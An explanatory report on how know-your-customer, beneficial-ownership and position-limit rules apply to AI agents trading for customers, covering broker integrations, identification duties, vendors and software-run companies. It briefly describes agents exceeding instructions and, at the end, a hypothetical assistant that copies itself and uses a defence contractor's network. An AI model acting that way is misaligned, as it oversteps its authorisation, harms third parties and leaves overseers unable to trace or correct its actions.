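# Know-your-customer rules and position limits for AI agents in financial markets

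## AI agents as traders, and the two questions market rules ask

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions without a human approving each step. In financial markets, it places orders and moves money for a principal, the person or company it acts for. Computers have traded for decades, but mostly by following rules written in advance. An agent that runs on a general-purpose language model works from instructions in ordinary language. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of a customer who wants less exposure if volatility rises dramatically. The agent has to decide what "dramatically" means, choose what to sell, and sell it.

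Since early 2026, retail brokers and crypto exchanges have let customers connect AI agents to live accounts. The rules that govern this trading are much older, and to apply them a regulator needs to know who is behind an order and how much of the market that person holds.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require brokers, banks and other financial firms to identify their customers, verify those identities and monitor the accounts afterwards. The rules are meant to keep out criminals and sanctioned persons, and to keep a name on file so that investigators can trace an order to it. Position limits cap how much of a contract one trader may hold. They are intended to stop any single trader from gaining enough of a market to push its price up or down.

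### How an agent reaches a market

In the more common route, the customer opens and funds an account with a broker, then links it to an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. The link is usually software that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in 2024. Brokers have long offered APIs, which let one program send commands to another. An MCP server presents those commands to a language model as a list of "tools" with descriptions, such as fetching a price, listing the holdings or placing an order. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) quotes Lincoln Murr of the crypto exchange Coinbase, who calls it a "nice wrapper" around an API. Once the customer has logged in and granted permission, the model can pick a tool, fill in the quantity and price, and send the order, which then follows the same path as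 any other customer's.

The other route has no broker. A self-custodied wallet is a blockchain account controlled directly with a secret key, which is a long number, rather than through a firm. Anyone can quickly generate a key on a laptop without giving a name. A program that holds the key can sign transactions, and the network checks only that the signature is valid. The program can then trade on a decentralised exchange, which is a program on the blockchain that swaps tokens by fixed rules. Since 2024, Coinbase has offered developers a kit for giving wallets to agents. In May 2026 it added a tool that connects assistants such as Claude to its Base blockchain, where, Fortune reported, they can help users trade and lend.

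Some agents also log in to the customer's ordinary account on the customer's behalf. Charles Schwab, one of the largest American brokers, is blocking such attempts, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). An agent that gets through with the right password looks like the customer in the broker's records.

### What brokers and exchanges have deployed

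Robinhood, an American retail broker, has published the most figures. It opened its platform to customers' agents on 27 May, as a beta version for shares only, according to its own announcement (Robinhood, 2026). Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) gives the same date, but Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, puts the launch in July. Options followed shortly after the May launch, Finder reports, and on 1 July the company confirmed that crypto was next.

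Adoni reported in August that the accounts had attracted at least 50,000 customers in a month, out of some 14 million active users. That month is counted from the wrong launch date, so the figure is more useful as a rough count of customers than as a measure of how fast they joined. Robinhood (2026) gave a firmer figure on 29 September, announcing that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, says the agents were "transacting" that often. That is a much bigger claim, because tool uses also include looking up a price. The total works out to about 200 uses per account per day, which is believable for software that keeps checking the market but hardly believable if every use is a retail trade.

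On the same day, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app for people who would never set up an MCP connection. In the demonstration Roberts describes, the customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types an instruction, such as buying 200 dollars of Ford stock. A planned feature called Loops would let customers give standing instructions, so that the agent could check the market every morning or trade through the night. Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company promised the agents "soon" to eligible customers in the United States.

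On Robinhood's 27 October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers could now trade through agents in the app and that agentic accounts held over 250 million dollars, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06 per cent of the almost 400 billion dollars that customers keep on the platform. Based on the number of agentic accounts in late September, the average would be around 1,700 dollars, or lower if more accounts have opened since. A typical agentic account is therefore far smaller than the positions that limits are meant to catch, although a few accounts could be large.

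Other firms moved within the same few months:

- The broker Public began rolling out its agents on 31 March, and SoFi launched a product called Composer in late June, by Finder's account.
- Coinbase for Agents appeared on 11 June, as SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) reported. It covered crypto derivatives as well as plain buying and selling from the start.
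- ThinkMarkets, a broker with licences in several countries, released a plug-in called Chelsea AI in June, through which Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT can operate a trader's account. Its chief executive told Adoni that most customers use it for analysis and research, though the trading volume it generates has picked up.
- The German firm Scalable Capital followed on 25 August. PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026) calls it the first bank in Europe to open its investment platform directly to outside assistants.
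- Interactive Brokers now lets eligible clients authorise agents to trade shares and options worldwide without confirming each order, according to Chen (2026), in *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries*.

The choice of model is narrower than the choice of broker. Adoni counts ten major brokers and platforms with MCP connections, and nine of them allow Claude.

Professional firms are more hesitant. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly half of capital-markets firms have generative AI in production but give it little autonomy. Traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents may go rogue and relationships matter in their business. So for now, the people handing whole accounts to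 agents are mostly retail customers with small sums.

The safeguards suit those customers. Robinhood confines the agent to a dedicated account, so it can lose only the money the customer puts there. It notifies the customer of each trade and provides a button to disconnect the agent, but it disclaims responsibility for what outside agents do. The in-app agents need the customer's approval for every trade by default, though the customer can turn this setting off. While the setting is on, the product is closer to an assistant that drafts orders than to a full agent.

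Coinbase offers a separate portfolio too, but the customer may give the agent the main account. SiliconANGLE said the set-up included spending limits, while Coinbase's own launch page listed maximum trade sizes and spending rules as still to come. Coinbase also monitors agents' payments, as it does other payments. The News International reports a pattern across the industry of capped order sizes, blocked withdrawals, a ban on trading with borrowed money, and human approval before the sale of long-term holdings.

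Nearly all of this protects customers from their own agents. A cap on order size does not limit the position a customer builds over fifty orders or holds at another broker.

### Orders, contracts and positions

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, either at the best price available or at a price no worse than one the trader names. Retail customers normally cannot send orders directly to a traditional exchange, so they use a broker, a licensed firm that keeps the account, checks the order and passes it on. The exchange matches buyers with sellers. Clearing is the next step, which makes sure that both sides deliver what they owe. In futures markets, a clearing house does this by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so traders don't have to rely on each other to pay. Brokers that are not members of a clearing house use a firm that is. At Robinhood,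 one subsidiary, Robinhood Financial, is the broker, and another, Robinhood Securities, does the clearing.

Under this division of labour, the broker knows the customer's name and sees the trades in that customer's account. The exchange sees orders from many brokers, usually under account codes. If a customer uses three brokers, each broker sees only the trades made through it.

Traders may buy and sell shares, of which a company has issued a definite number, or derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else. A futures contract commits one side to buy and the other to sell a set amount of something, such as oil or wheat, at an agreed price on a later date. Most traders get out before that date by making the opposite trade. An event contract pays a fixed sum, often one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to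 a chance of roughly 30 per cent. Two traders who agree on a price can create a new futures or event contract, so the number of these contracts has no natural limit.

A trader's position is the net amount held. A trader who has bought 12 wheat futures and sold 5 of the same contract is 7 contracts long and gains if the price rises. One who has sold more than they have bought is short and gains if the price falls. Position limits apply mainly to derivatives, so they matter more for AI agents as the agents gain access to those products. In May, Robinhood's agents could trade only shares, but the company said support for options, event contracts and futures was coming.

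Open interest is the number of outstanding contracts in a market. People easily confuse it with trading volume, but an example shows the difference. Three traders, A, B and C, start with no contracts.

| Trade | A's position | B's position | C's position | Open interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells 10 contracts to B | 10 short | 10 long | 0 | 10 |
| B sells 4 to C | 10 short | 6 long | 4 long | 10 |
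| B sells 6 back to A | 4 short | 0 | 4 long | 4 |

The first trade creates ten contracts. The second creates none, because C takes over four that B already held. The third cancels six, because B closes six long contracts and A closes six short ones. Volume over the three trades is 20, and open interest ends at 4. At every step, open interest equals the sum of all long positions, which equals the sum of all short positions.

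### Why a limit depends on identity

Suppose an exchange allows each trader at most 1,000 contracts. One person who wants 4,500 opens five accounts under five names and holds 900 contracts in each. Every account is within the limit, but the person holds four and a half times what the rule permits. In general, a trader who wants N contracts under a limit of L needs N divided by L accounts, rounded up, and the exchange must believe that they belong to different people. A per-person limit therefore works only if the exchange can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

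Mistakes about identity can also make a trader look bigger. A person who is 900 long in one account and 900 short in another has no net exposure to the price, but anyone who thinks the accounts belong to two people sees two large positions. Calculating a trader's total position is easy once somebody has established which accounts belong to the trader. Verifying identity doesn't depend on positions in the same way, since a broker can verify a customer's name without knowing the customer's positions elsewhere.

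Much depends on how an agent reaches the market. An agentic account at a broker belongs to a customer whom the broker has to identify, so if that customer runs five agents there, the broker can still add up what they hold. Five blockchain wallets have separate keys and no names attached, so a trader could get around a per-wallet limit by generating another key. Trading without a broker is already substantial. Tenev put the volume on decentralised exchanges on Robinhood's own blockchain, which opened on 1 July, at over 100 billion dollars by late October. That figure includes trading by both people and programs.

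An open-interest cap, which limits the total number of contracts outstanding in a market, avoids part of this difficulty. Splitting 4,500 long contracts among five accounts doesn't change open interest, so an exchange can enforce the cap without knowing who the traders are. But the cap would not stop one trader from using up the entire limit.

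## The customer: whose identity is checked when an agent trades

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is the reason American brokers must identify their customers, including those who trade through agents. Congress left the details to regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), wrote the rule for securities brokers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and FinCEN adopted a matching rule for futures brokers in *Customer Identification Programs For Futures Commission Merchants and Introducing Brokers* (2003).

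### What the identification rules require

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules for Brokers or Dealers in Securities* (2014) define an account as a formal relationship with a broker for trading, lending or safekeeping securities, and a customer as "a person that opens a new account". The Code's *Rules for Futures Commission Merchants and Introducing Brokers in Commodities* (2021) use almost the same words for futures, but add that when one firm introduces a customer and another holds the account, the person is a customer of both.

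In *Customer Identification Programs for Broker-Dealers* (2003), the SEC and FinCEN explained that the person who "opens" an account is the named accountholder, even if someone else fills in the forms. Their July 2002 proposal had also counted anyone with authority to trade in the account. Nine commenters asked them to leave such people out, and the agencies agreed because checking them all would draw resources away from customers and accounts that carry more risk. A broker therefore does not normally have to verify the identity of whoever trades for a customer. But if the customer is a company or other entity whose identity the broker cannot verify in the usual ways, the broker must look at the individuals who control the account.

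For the customer, the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) has four main steps:

1. Before opening the account, the broker collects a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. Americans give a taxpayer number, and foreigners can give a passport number instead.
2. Within a reasonable time before or after opening, the broker verifies these details. It can use documents such as a driving licence, or compare the details with a credit agency's records. The standard is a "reasonable belief" that the broker knows who the customer is. The broker also needs procedures for when it can't reach that belief, including when to refuse or close an account.
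3. The broker screens the name against government lists of known or suspected terrorists.
4. The broker keeps the identifying details until five years after the account closes, and its notes on how it verified them for five years after making them.

Continuing due diligence is a separate duty that lasts as long as the account. The broker has to understand what the customer wants the account for, use that to build a risk profile, and monitor transactions for suspicious activity. Agents may make this monitoring harder. Gorelov argues in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that banks built their monitoring systems to notice departures from normal human behaviour, so constant automated activity can confuse those systems. Brokers seem likely to have the same problem. If an account suddenly starts trading through the night, the customer may have just connected an agent, or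 a thief may have taken over the account.

These monitoring duties may soon change. FinCEN's proposed rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), would amend the programme rules for brokers, banks and other firms. Comments closed on 9 June, and the accounting firm BDO reported that FinCEN had set no target date for a final version.

Securities brokers have a third duty under Rule 2090 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. They must use reasonable diligence to know the "essential facts" about each customer, including the authority of each person who acts for that customer. If a customer's nephew sells shares on the customer's behalf, the broker must use reasonable diligence to know whether he is authorized to do so, even though the identification rule doesn't require the broker to check his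 passport. An AI agent is not a person, so the wording of Rule 2090 doesn't clearly extend to it. A broker that provides the connection will at least know that somebody logged in as the customer and switched it on.

European Union law follows the same sequence of identifying, verifying and monitoring, but its anti-money-laundering directive keeps a check that the American agencies dropped. A firm must identify anyone who claims to act for a customer and confirm that they have the authority to do so. A European broker would therefore have to identify a human manager who trades for a customer, but it could not do the same for software, which has no legal identity to check. In July 2027, most of these duties will move to a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

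### Why an agent is not a customer

FinCEN's rules define a "person" as an individual, a company, a partnership, a trust or another body with legal personality. No AI system qualifies, and an agent has no date of birth or taxpayer number to put on an account application. If someone tried to open an account in the agent's own name, that human would probably be the customer, because the rules treat an individual who opens an account for "an entity that is not a legal person" as the customer. The agencies wrote this provision with civic clubs in mind, but the wording also fits software quite well.

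Brokers' contracts describe the agent in two ways. Public's terms call its agent a tool for entering the customer's own instructions, which makes the resulting trades "self-directed". Under Robinhood's terms, on the page *Put institutional power to work*, the customer authorises outside agents to view account data and trade on the customer's behalf. This makes the agent closer to an authorised user, such as a spouse with permission to place orders. Under either description, the agent's orders bind the customer. American agency law, which governs people who act for others, generally treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so an AI agent generally isn't an "agent" in the legal sense.

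The label does affect which other firms have duties. A customer of Robinhood's managed-portfolio service signs the *RAM Advisory Agreement*, which appoints Robinhood's advisory arm "agent-in-fact with full authority" to trade without notice or approval. An AI agent with trade approvals turned off has much the same power over the money in its account. But the advisory arm is a registered firm that owes the customer a duty of loyalty and care, and there may be no such firm behind the AI agent.

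### Is every trade attributable to someone?

The argument that existing identity rules are enough for AI agents can be put in three lines:

1. Every account has an identified person behind it.
2. That person authorised the agent.
3. Therefore, every trade the agent makes is attributable to that person.

The argument works well for most retail customers, because the customer the broker identified usually also set up the agent. Robinhood has reported about 200,000 customers with agentic accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trading through them, according to Finder.

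A broker need only identify the accountholder, so the people behind an account may not be identified. If the holder is a trust, the broker doesn't have to identify its beneficiaries. Nor does it have to identify the clients behind an omnibus account, in which an intermediary pools its clients' trades under its own name. Companies raise a similar problem, since identifying a company doesn't identify its ultimate owners.

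In April 2026 the financial technology company Meow launched a service that lets AI agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, apply for business bank accounts. Crawford explains in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (2026) that the agent takes the application through the identity checks, but the user completes sensitive steps through a secure link. By default the agent cannot move money without approval. Meow's press release describes agents that issue cards and send payments "all autonomously", but this seems to refer to what a customer can permit, since Crawford lists transfers and card spending as settings that the customer controls.

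This is a bank account rather than a brokerage account, but the securities rule is clear that filling in the forms doesn't make anyone the customer. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* reaches the same conclusion for Meow, where the account belongs to the verified human or company. If an agent supplies the name, address and documents, the broker or bank still needs evidence from a step that only the named person can complete. Meow's secure link could be that step if the agent cannot open it and complete the check itself. In May, Meow added a service that also lets an agent form the company. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, advertises that each agent can run its own company, with its own account.

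The argument does not apply to self-custodied wallets. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems such as OpenClaw, open-source software in which the language model controls a wallet's secret key directly or has delegated power to sign with it. Such a wallet is not an "account" under the rules because no broker is involved. A person may well have set up the agent and instructed it, but no firm has a record of who that was. If the agent later brings its tokens to a regulated exchange, the exchange has to identify whoever opens the account there, but that check happens after the trading and doesn't by itself show who controlled the wallet earlier.

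### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Authorisation is easy to establish when a human approves each trade. It becomes harder to pin down as the agent gains freedom. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the agent does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Analyses and recommends | Takes every action |
| 1, supervised | Makes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits | Approves exceptions |
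| 2, delegated | Makes a broad range of transactions within set policies | Reviews periodically |
| 3, fully autonomous | Manages a whole portfolio | Sets goals and constraints |

The customer agrees to particular trades or narrow types of trade at the lower levels, but lets the agent choose at the upper levels, where it may be impossible to tell whether a given purchase was within the instructions.

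Suppose a customer tells an agent to put 200 dollars into Ford shares and the agent spends 2,000. The broker receives a valid order through a connection the customer opened. The only record of the customer's instruction may be a conversation with the AI company. Robinhood warns in its terms that agents may misinterpret instructions or behave unexpectedly, and it puts the whole risk on the customer. Under its *EU Crypto User Agreement*, Robinhood may treat every order placed through the account as authorised by the customer. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that a customer would be very unlikely to get an agent's trades declared invalid under current terms.

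The law on human representatives often produces the same result. If a customer lets a broker believe that the nephew may trade, the customer is usually bound by the nephew's orders, even those that break a private instruction. This is reasonable because the broker cannot see the instruction and the customer chose the nephew. If customers could cancel an agent's losing trades by showing that it had misunderstood them, they could keep the gains from its mistakes and avoid the losses. However, the present approach means a customer can lose money through an error that they neither made nor could have noticed in time. Gorelov sees a similar gap in banking, where consumer-protection rules may not make the bank liable for an error by an agent that the customer authorised.

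When an account is stolen, the named customer hasn't authorised the trades made in it. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA has seen a notable increase in account takeovers over the past year. Criminals have also used brokers' logins, which give access to every account that a broker's representative handles. If a thief connects an agent to a hijacked account, the record points to the victim. Besides the name on the account, investigators need to know who granted the agent access, which version of it acted, and what its instructions were. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects the first question in a lawsuit to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened.

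### A vendor that trades for hundreds of customers

Suppose 400 people each open an account at a broker and rent the same trading agent from a vendor. The vendor chose the strategy, runs the agent on its own computers and can change its settings overnight. The broker has identified all 400 customers and can attribute every trade to one of them. But the vendor picked the trades, and the identification rule doesn't require the broker to check who the vendor is. This follows from the agencies' decision in 2003 to leave people with authority over an account out of the rule. The vendor's control also matters for position limits, which can depend on who controls the trading in several accounts.

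Securities law could regulate the vendor mainly by requiring it to register as an investment adviser. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is broadly someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A vendor that charges a subscription and chooses its customers' trades seems to fit this definition. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal advice, such as newsletters, fall outside the Act. A vendor might claim the same exclusion, but its agent, unlike a newsletter, places orders, and advice adjusted to a customer's holdings is hard to call impersonal.

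The case is weaker for a company that sells software which customers run with their own rules, and it is least clear for a general-purpose AI company whose assistant trades only because a customer connected it. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, leaves open whether the adviser would be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. The lawyers expect the SEC to settle this case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation. They say the definition of "broker" is equally unsettled for firms that build the systems carrying an agent's orders to the market. For now, the best guide is probably how much the vendor decides about the trades. A vendor that chooses them for paying customers should expect to register, however its contract describes the product.

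Futures law has a parallel category, the commodity trading advisor. Its small-adviser exemption applies only to advisers that have no more than 15 clients in a year and don't present themselves to the public as advisers, so a vendor with 400 clients wouldn't qualify.

Whether the vendor is a money transmitter depends on its control over customers' money. In broad terms, a transmitter accepts money or a substitute for it from one person and passes it on to another person or place. A vendor that can place orders but not withdraw funds does neither. FinCEN's 2019 guidance on virtual currency treats wallets similarly. A company that holds customers' tokens and moves them on request is generally a transmitter, but one that only supplies wallet software and leaves the keys with its users is not. A vendor that keeps the keys to its customers' wallets and can send tokens out of them therefore risks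 being a transmitter, in which case it would have to register with FinCEN and run an anti-money-laundering programme.

FinCEN has postponed its anti-money-laundering rule for investment advisers from January 2026 to January 2028. Until then, a vendor that registered as an adviser would owe its customers an adviser's duties but would have no obligation under that rule to report suspicious trading. The broker would still have to monitor each of the 400 accounts.

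### Who answers for the agent

Brokers hold that the customer alone is responsible for an agent. A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how agents are built and what they do. The company's terms add that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. This position has some logic because customers at a self-directed broker have always made their own decisions, whether they took their ideas from a newspaper or a spreadsheet. The customer also picks the agent and writes its instructions, and the broker cannot inspect the model. Gerber agrees that someone who gives an agent permission is responsible "as though you did it yourself".

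Critics reply that a broker that offers the connection still has duties of its own. In a June letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, and five colleagues asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any obligation, including supervision, record-keeping and the duty to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation. They also asked when an agent's developer must register. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith writing from a British perspective, warns that supporting a particular AI tool might imply that a broker approves of it, and that a broker that earns a fee on each transaction has a reason to welcome agents that trade around the clock.

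It is fairly clear that a contract can decide whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but cannot release the broker from duties to the government. The Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with it, and a customer cannot excuse a broker from identifying customers or reporting suspicious transactions. A broker may decline to monitor the agent but must still monitor the account. Aristidou told Adoni that "The AI did it" is no defence to inadequate surveillance.

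The duty to act in the customer's best interest is harder to apply, because it arises only when the broker recommends something. If a customer connects Claude from outside and Claude buys Ford shares, the broker can plausibly say that it recommended nothing. That argument is less convincing for the agents inside Robinhood's own app. The company advertises them as ready to scan the market and review the customer's portfolio, and its spokesperson told Adoni that support staff can see what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. A firm that designs the product and can review its behaviour has more opportunity to prevent harm than one that only accepts orders, so disclaimers written for outside agents suit such a product poorly.

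Regulators have so far stated principles that leave this point open. SEC chairman Paul Atkins, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He did not say whether a broker counts as deploying an agent that its customer chose. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* confirms that existing rules apply when member firms use AI, but doesn't settle what happens when their customers use it. The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. Two weeks later, the blog elmerdata.ai found no public reply, though it noted that agencies often answer such letters late or privately.

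FINRA's annual report, published on 7 December, comes closer to practical advice. The safeguards Almazora lists include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access for agents to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The advice appears to concern agents that firms use in their own operations, so a broker could follow it fully and still accept orders from its customers' agents.

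## The beneficial owner: who stands behind an entity that an AI runs

The beneficial owner of a company is the human who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on its trading account. In the United States, FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) requires brokers and banks to identify that person. They had no such duty before, and FinCEN argued that this let criminals and corrupt officials use the financial system anonymously. If an AI runs the company, the beneficial owner may be the only human connected with it.

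### The ownership test and the control test

The current rule is in the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A company that opens an account must name the people who meet either of two tests:

- **Ownership:** every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 per cent or more of the company.
- **Control:** one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as a chief executive or managing member.

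At most four people can own 25 per cent each, and some companies have no owner with a stake that large. Every company subject to the rule must also name one person under the control test. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, therefore puts the number of beneficial owners at one to five.

Suppose a company called Harbour opens a brokerage account. Two other companies own Harbour, Alder with 60 per cent and Birch with 40 per cent, and four people own those two companies. Multiplying the percentages along each chain of ownership and adding the results gives each person's indirect stake in Harbour.

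| Person | Share of Alder | Share of Birch | Stake in Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0% | 30% + 0% = 30% |
| Ben | 30% | 20% | 18% + 8% = 26% |
| Cleo | 20% | 30% | 12% + 12% = 24% |
| Dev | 0% | 50% | 0% + 20% = 20% |

Harbour must name Ana and Ben. Ben qualifies only because his two stakes count together. Cleo and Dev own 44 per cent between them, but neither reaches the threshold, so the broker will hear of Dev only if Harbour names him as the person in control. (Position limits use a lower ownership threshold of 10 per cent, for a different purpose.)

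The broker has to verify the identity of everyone Harbour names, but it may rely on Harbour's statement that these are the right people unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement. A passport check can therefore confirm Ana's identity but not her 30 per cent stake. A company can also legally have no owner who meets the ownership test, for example if five friends each hold 20 per cent.

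The rule exempts some customers, including listed companies, banks, registered investment advisers and registered commodity trading advisors. A vendor of trading agents that registers as an adviser would not have to name its owners to a broker under this rule, presumably because a regulator already supervises it.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The due diligence rule makes companies disclose their owners to their broker or bank. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, was meant to make companies report them to the government as well. FinCEN would keep this information in a database that investigators could search.

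Most of that second system no longer exists. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted American companies and American owners on an interim basis. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the exemption was now permanent. FinCEN said it would delete the information Americans had already supplied. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state or Tribal jurisdiction must still report, and they do not have to report their American owners.

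The change may not survive the courts. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says that the rule exempts 99.9 per cent of businesses and that FinCEN plans to finish deleting ownership data by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that nobody outside the agency seems to know whether the deletion has begun. FinCEN also put the rule into effect the day it was published, but GAO's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that it should have waited 60 days. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reported in June that more than two dozen Republican attorneys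 general want the Supreme Court to hear a case against the Act itself.

Brokers must still identify a company's owners, but since 13 February 2026 FinCEN has not required them to do so each time the company opens an account. They must do it only when the company opens its first account with the broker, when the broker learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier answer, or when the broker's own risk procedures call for it. A company that trades only from self-custodied wallets has no broker to identify its owners, and if it is American, it now does not have to name them to FinCEN either.

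Europe is moving the other way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) takes effect on 10 July 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. It too sets the ownership threshold at 25 per cent, and its Article 52, *Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024), prescribes the multiplication used for Harbour. Article 51, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024), requires firms to look for people who control a company by other means even after they have found its owners. Member states also keep registers of beneficial owners, but the public can no longer search them freely. The EU's highest court ruled in November 2022 that unrestricted access violated the right to privacy, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative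 framework on beneficial ownership* (2026).

Both systems are based on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' defences against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that authorities can quickly get accurate information on who owns a company, through a public body's register or an equally efficient alternative. Recommendation 25 covers trusts in a similar way. FATF cannot make law, but a poor assessment can make foreign banks wary of a country. Because the United States exempts its own companies, it will probably find it harder to show that it meets Recommendation 24.

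### Companies without owners

All these rules assume that a company has a human owner somewhere. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2015 that existing law may already allow a company to have none. Bayern's method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of company whose members set most of its rules in an operating agreement:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
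2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person puts money into the LLC and then resigns as a member.

If this works, the LLC can still own property and sign contracts, but it has no human members and a program makes its decisions.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, called such companies "algorithmic entities" in a 2018 article. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses because the arrangement would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also worried that such companies would register wherever the law was weakest.

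Existing statutes appear to prevent this. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. LLCs need not have directors, but the model LLC law that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement may be able to override the 90-day rule, or that two LLCs could own each other so that neither ever runs out of members.

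That answer depends on a court reading the statute very literally. A judge could well decide that legislators never meant to allow a company with nobody in it, and look for the person who set it up. But Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws recognising organisations that govern themselves through a "consensus algorithm", so legislators there evidently do not object to management by software, although the organisations they had in mind still have members. A memberless company therefore looks legally fragile, but it can't be ruled out.

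The due diligence rule could still work for an entity that has no owner. Charities and other nonprofit corporations have no owners in the ordinary sense, so the rule applies only the control test to them.

### When the only decision-maker is software

Suppose the owners of Harbour dismiss their manager and put an AI agent in charge. Ana and Ben still meet the ownership test. Under the control test, Harbour cannot name the agent, because the rule requires an "individual". It can name Ana if she has the authority to replace the agent or switch it off. That would be an honest answer, because the test concerns responsibility rather than daily decisions. A chief executive who leaves all the trading to employees also passes. The broker then has someone to hold responsible, but it may not know that software chooses the trades.

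A memberless company run by software has no such person. It cannot truthfully complete the form, so a careful broker would turn it away. The founder's easiest workaround is to pay someone to sign as manager. The broker would check the signer's passport, find it genuine, and probably open the account. A broker might become suspicious if the same person signed for forty companies, but if each company used a different broker, each broker would see the name only once. A federal database could have helped investigators connect the forty companies, but American companies are exempt from reporting to it.

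There is another gap if the founder opens the account as an ordinary human owner and resigns a month later. Before February 2026, the company would have had to name its owners again when it opened its next account. Now it can rely on its old answer when it opens more accounts at the same broker, unless the broker has reason to doubt that answer.

The European Union's definition suits these cases a little better. *Beneficial ownership through control* (2024), Article 53 of the regulation, defines control as the "possibility" of exercising significant influence and imposing decisions. Someone who could overrule the agent but never does would seem to qualify. The head of a vendor that can reprogram the agent remotely might also qualify, even without owning a share in the company. But a beneficial owner must be a natural person in Europe too, and firms would still have to find out who holds this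 power.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues call tying an AI's actions to a human "thin" identity. They compare it to KYC rules. Beneficial ownership rules serve much the same purpose for companies. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which means telling AI agents apart. Each unit the law recognises should have stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

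In the paper's opening example, a household asks an AI assistant to improve its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the AIs involved has been using a defence contractor's network. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use the network or how many agents there were.

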